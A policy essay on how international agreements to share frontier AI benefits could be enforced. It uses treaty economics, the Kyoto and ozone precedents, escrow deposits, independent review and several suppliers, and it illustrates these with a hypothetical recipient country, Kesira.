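Suppose contributing to an AI fund costs a state 5 units and brings it benefits worth 3, such as new customers for its firms. The state would lose 2 by contributing, so it defaults, even if its contribution would be worth 12 to other countries. Now suppose a state that defaults is also excluded from something worth 4 to it. By defaulting, it would give up benefits worth 7 in total, which is more than the 5 it would spend by contributing, so it contributes.

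The threat has its full value only if the state is sure the others will carry it out. If the state thinks there is a 40% chance they will, exclusion has an expected cost of 1.6 and default costs only 4.6, so the state defaults. With these numbers, the chance must exceed 50% to deter default. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that threats usually become less credible as they become more severe, so a harsher penalty may not solve the problem.

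One example of a credible threat comes from a World Trade Organization dispute. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, which the organisation ruled illegal. This gave the European Union the right to retaliate, and it planned tariffs on products such as citrus fruit from Florida, a state President George W. Bush needed to win in the next election. He lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to begin. The EU could act alone and aim its tariffs at the country that had broken the rules.

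Countries could avoid the Kyoto Protocol's penalty for exceeding their emissions limits. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But the next limit needed that country's consent, so it could demand a generous one to cancel out the penalty. It could also miss the new limit and postpone the extra cuts again. An AI fund would have the same weakness if it added 30% to unpaid contributions and then let each state negotiate its next share.

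Barrett argues that a climate treaty must attract countries, make them comply and also require them to do a lot. Progress on one often makes another harder to achieve. When negotiators add penalties, governments may insist on easier duties so that they are never penalized. Nearly every country joined the 1992 climate convention, and by 2008 all its members were complying, but it did not require them to cut emissions.

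Environmental treaties also have a built-in penalty for leaving that AI sharing mostly lacks. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements*, which applies the theory to infectious disease, explains that when a country leaves, the remaining members reduce their own efforts, and the extra pollution or disease harms the leaver too. If a frontier state left an AI fund and the other donors gave less, the harm would fall on the clinics and barely affect the frontier state.

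### What exclusion could cost a state that already leads

The agreement would therefore need something else that a frontier state wants, because frontier AI cannot be withheld from the United States. The United States does rely on other countries for some of what it needs. Dennis and colleagues note that it had to coordinate its chip controls with Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea because of their places in the supply chain. The *Pax Silica Declaration*, a joint statement by the United States and its partners on AI supply chains, calls a reliable supply chain "indispensable" to their economic security.

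This kind of leverage can work. In October 2025 China announced broad export controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. Within weeks it agreed to suspend them for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that had extended its trade blacklist to subsidiaries of the listed companies. But China was defending its own companies. A Dutch threat to withhold chipmaking machines to make Washington pay for clinics in Kesira would not be credible, because the Netherlands would lose a great deal by carrying it out and Washington could retaliate.

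Customers are a more realistic source of pressure. Suppose State A owes the fund $525 million a year, and its firms make $1 billion a year in profit by selling $4 billion of AI to governments in the agreement. If all those governments stopped buying, the firms would lose the full $1 billion. If only a third did, the firms would lose $333 million, which is less than A's contribution, so A might still prefer to default. Each government also has a reason to keep buying and leave the punishment to others, since this avoids disrupting its own AI supply.

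Recipients could reduce this temptation by agreeing in advance to act together. Barrett and Dannenberg (2022), in *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements*, studied a similar choice using theory and an experiment. They found that when countries decide separately whether to link trade to a shared goal such as limiting climate change, linking is unreliable even in the best case, because each country's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. The ozone treaty avoided this problem by writing its trade restrictions into the agreement. Its members also had their own reason to apply the restrictions, because they did not want production to move to non-member countries.

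Buyers who boycotted AI would have to give up a service they wanted, unless another supplier offered one about as good. Exclusion from public contracts would therefore cost a frontier state most when recipients include some large markets and can buy elsewhere.

### Telling new sharing from business as usual

Nobody can punish a default that looks like compliance. Suppose a frontier firm reports that it gave Kesira and its three neighbours $10 million of AI help in a year:

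| What the firm reported | Reported value | What would have happened anyway | New sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales to banks and phone companies | $4 million | All of it | $0 |
| Half-price access for clinics, on services with a list price of $6 million | $3 million | Large customers normally get 30% off, worth $1.8 million | $1.2 million |
| Training moved from an existing aid programme | $2 million | All of it | $0 |
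| Free computing time for universities | $1 million | None of it | $1 million |
| Total | $10 million | $7.8 million | $2.2 million |

The third column is the baseline, an estimate of what would have happened without the duty. For a firm, this depends on its usual discounts, which it knows and has a strong incentive to keep secret. Donors have taken advantage of loose baselines before, since many programmes that governments report under the WTO's patent agreement look like ordinary aid.

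Last year's figure is the simplest baseline, but AI use is growing quickly even without an agreement. If Kesira's clinics made 10 million subsidised requests last year and 15 million this year, the firm could claim 5 million as new. But if use grew by 40% in similar countries outside the agreement, the clinics would probably have reached 14 million anyway, and the duty would have added only 1 million. This comparison would be harder to make if the agreement succeeded, because few similar countries would remain outside it.

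The Kyoto Protocol shows how a generous baseline can weaken a duty. Russia's limit was its 1990 emissions, but by 2005 it was emitting nearly 29% less, largely because its economy had collapsed and changed after the Soviet Union broke up. Russia could sell the unused allowance, and the buyer could then comply without anyone acting to cut emissions. Barrett also describes refrigerant factories that earned credits for destroying HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas and by-product. The credits could earn them almost twice as much as the refrigerant, so they had a reason to produce more of both. An AI firm could similarly raise its list prices to make its discounts look larger, or delay a free service until it counted towards a duty.

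A sharing duty is safer to define by something an outsider can count. A state could owe a fixed payment to the fund, or a firm could owe a fixed number of computing hours that recipients actually use. Neither duty requires anyone to estimate what the firm would have done otherwise. A state could still make the payment by cutting its other aid, so reviewers should compare its total aid, including the payment, with its average over the previous few years. They would miss some relabelling, but a donor could no longer count ordinary sales as sharing.

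### What a government can require of its firms

Once a state owes something only its firms can supply, it has to get them to supply it. A home government has four main tools:

| Tool | What it could require | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Some chips or computing time for recipients, as a condition of permission to export or to build a very large data centre | The government needs legal authority for the condition |
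| Procurement | Preference for bidders that offer the same model to foreign clinics | It affects only firms that want the contract |
| Tax | Payment into the fund, or a credit for new sharing | A parliament has to pass it and can repeal it |
| Contract | A set service for named recipients, at an agreed price | The firm has to agree, and the government normally has to pay |

Licences may be the strongest of these tools because they can control access to chips. Belfield suggests that governments could let developers assemble the huge numbers of chips needed for frontier training only if they follow safety rules, and expects oversight to concentrate on five to ten very large companies. A government could also make sharing a condition of the same permission. The United States already licenses some chip exports, but its export-control law forbids fees for processing applications, so a compulsory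 payment to the fund would probably need a separate law.

A tax is the most dependable way to raise money because a firm cannot decline it, but a tax does not make engineers travel to Kesira. A contract can specify their visits, how well the model must work in each language, and the compensation for an interruption. The contract should also let Kesira's health ministry sue, because the government that signed it may not want a public dispute with one of its largest companies.

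A president can cancel a duty that a predecessor created by executive order. In 2023 President Biden ordered AI developers to tell the government how their models had performed in safety tests. President Trump cancelled that order on his first day back in office, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). An act of Congress would last longer but is much harder to pass.

Governments may lack the political will to enforce sharing duties more than they lack the legal power. In March 2026 AI companies signed a pledge to pay for the electricity grid improvements that their data centres require, according to the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026). The government had an obvious reason to press them, since American voters pay electricity bills. It has no such electoral reason to press them on behalf of patients in Kesira,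 who do not vote in American elections.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed a White House accord on the safety of their most advanced models. The accord contains no duty to share anything, but it is a recent example of what a government can get from these firms without a law. The firms agreed to internal controls, outside audits and review by a committee of each company's board. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that the government announced no means of enforcing it.

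The deadlines came two months later. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committee meet by 31 January as well.

Dates make it much easier to see whether a company has kept its word. If the deadline for hiring an auditor is 1 January, anyone can ask that day whether the company has hired one. It will be harder to tell whether the auditor is any good, because the company chooses it. A sharing accord could use similar deadlines, such as 1,000 clinics connected by June, and the fund could choose the auditor. But unless a firm had also signed a contract, the fund could only publicise its failure to meet a deadline. The government could make the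 safety accord itself binding, an option it was considering when the firms signed, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

### Leaving the agreement or turning to a rival

A state that dislikes a penalty can leave the treaty that imposes it. Barrett concludes that penalties must therefore apply to countries that stay out as well as to members that cheat. Otherwise the worst offenders have the most reason to withdraw.

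A supplier's withdrawal can also undo the safeguards. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits and inspections in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left in 2018 and reimposed its sanctions. Wasil and colleagues report that inspectors confirmed Iran was still complying at first, but that it complied less as the sanctions intensified. If the United States stopped supplying Kesira, Kesira's government might see little reason to keep American inspectors in its data centre.

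An AI agreement could require a year's notice before withdrawal and full payment during that year. This would give recipients time to find a replacement, but a determined government could still ignore the notice period. Russia halted inspections under the New START nuclear treaty and then suspended its participation in 2023, and the United States could do little except respond in kind.

Rivalry between the United States and China makes it harder to punish recipients. If one cuts off a country for leaking chips or weights, the other may offer a replacement, at least for the models. A supplier may also ignore a breach for fear of losing an ally. The two could agree not to supply a suspended country, but each would have to trust the other to turn away a customer. Neither should be able to veto a suspension. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls, decides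 by consensus, and Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia has used this rule to block updates to the group's control lists.

Recipients gain something from the same rivalry, because a supplier that treats them badly may lose them. The rivalry may even make frontier states more generous. But that generosity is likely to go to countries that both sides want as allies, and a small, poor country with little strategic value may receive few offers.

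### When a supplier uses access as pressure

Dennis and colleagues warn that frontier states could use benefit sharing to coerce recipients. A government might restrict a technology that would otherwise have spread through the market, then offer to ease the restriction in return for concessions. It could report this as sharing, even though the recipient had only recovered part of what it lost. The baseline for measuring sharing should therefore include what a country could have bought before the restriction.

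The supplier can also apply pressure later. After a country has accepted cheap access, closed its old systems and trained its staff to use the new one, the supplier can threaten to end the service unless the country changes some unrelated policy. Dennis and colleagues point out that a broken promise can leave a recipient more vulnerable than if it had never received the help. For instance, if Kesira's clinics had abandoned their paper forms, they could not return to them in a week.

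A cut-off in India shows how quickly dependence on a foreign technology provider can matter. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services, including email, to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned the refiner. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. The case involved office software rather than advanced AI. India had not adopted the European sanctions, and they were not designed to put pressure on India, but they still interrupted an Indian company's work. Nayara could sue at home because Microsoft does business in India, but a ministry in a small country might have no such court to turn to.

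A supplier can end deliveries to enforce a safeguard or to apply political pressure, so it should not be the only judge of whether ending them is justified. If inspectors find that Kesira has resold chips, ending deliveries is a proportionate response. If the supplier ends them because Kesira voted against it at the UN, Kesira should be able to get an independent ruling and compensation. A supplier will sometimes have both motives, so the ruling should depend on whether the breach happened and how serious it was.

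### Suspension, deposits, review and several suppliers

No single remedy deals with all these failures:

| Remedy | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension | A recipient that misuses chips or a model | It can harm patients, and a frontier state has little access to lose |
| Escrowed funds | A state that does not pay or a firm that does not deliver | They have to put the money in first |
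| Independent review | Disputes over baselines, quality or an alleged breach | Reviewers cannot compel anyone |
| Several suppliers | A cut-off, for whatever reason | It costs more, and the suppliers may answer to the same government |

Suspension should begin with the benefits most closely tied to the breach. A country that resells chips could lose new deliveries while its clinics keep remote access to a model. A frontier state might lose its vote on the fund's spending, and its firms might lose the right to bid for the fund's contracts. Wasil and colleagues describe how Syria lost some of its rights in the organisation that polices the chemical weapons ban after using such weapons. A loss of this kind, however, is mainly a formal condemnation. Recipients could suspend their own promises in response to non-payment, as the ozone treaty partly allows. But they should keep their safeguards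 against theft and dangerous misuse, because suspending them would endanger people who had no part in the dispute.

Escrow, in which a neutral custodian holds money and releases it under conditions fixed in advance, can supply the penalty that exclusion does not. In the earlier example, forfeiting a deposit of 4 would deter a state from defaulting as much as losing 4 through exclusion would, and no other country has to give up anything to impose the penalty. If State A's benefits are three-fifths of its $525 million bill, or $315 million, any deposit above $210 million makes paying cheaper than defaulting that year. If A's payment is 60 days late, the custodian gives the deposit to the recipients. A then has no deposit left to lose unless it pays another.

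*Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* proposes a related arrangement in which a common fund pays members that cut their emissions. Its model gives countries a reason to join, comply and stay. For AI, the hard part would be persuading a frontier state to make the first deposit, when it could keep the money and promise to be generous later. Governments sometimes pay in advance when they want something in return, so the deposit might be easiest to obtain when recipients accept safeguards. The custodian should be outside the donor's legal reach and should hold cash, because computing time cannot be stored and chips lose value quickly.

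Independent reviewers could settle whether sharing was new, whether a model worked as promised and whether a recipient had broken a safeguard. They would need to see firms' prices and capacity records, and firms would object. The United States once rejected a method of verifying compliance with the biological weapons treaty partly because it might expose companies' secrets. Reviewers could examine such records under confidentiality rules and publish only their conclusions, but publicity alone may not be enough to enforce these duties. Barrett, who tested a game modelled on the Paris Agreement's system of pledges and reviews, told Inside Climate News that such a system does not assure countries that others will act (*Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*). A review would have more effect if its finding automatically released a deposit.

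A second supplier limits the damage if the first breaks its promise, though it does not make the first keep it. If each of two suppliers had a 10% chance of stopping service in a given year, and the two risks were unrelated, the chance of losing both that year would be 1%. Two American firms would not give Kesira that protection, because one order from Washington could stop them both. A model from another country, or one that the ministry runs itself, would be a better backup. The ministry would have to test it in all four languages and train nurses to use it before an emergency, and it would be fair for donors to pay for that.

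Barrett's broader advice is to divide a difficult problem into separate, linked agreements, so that the part that is hardest to enforce does not weaken the rest. An AI agreement could be divided similarly, with deposits to secure cash contributions, inspections to check chip sharing, and contracts that require compensation when clinic services are interrupted. A frontier state that refused to share chips could still join the other agreements, and 400 clinics could stay open during a dispute over one data centre.
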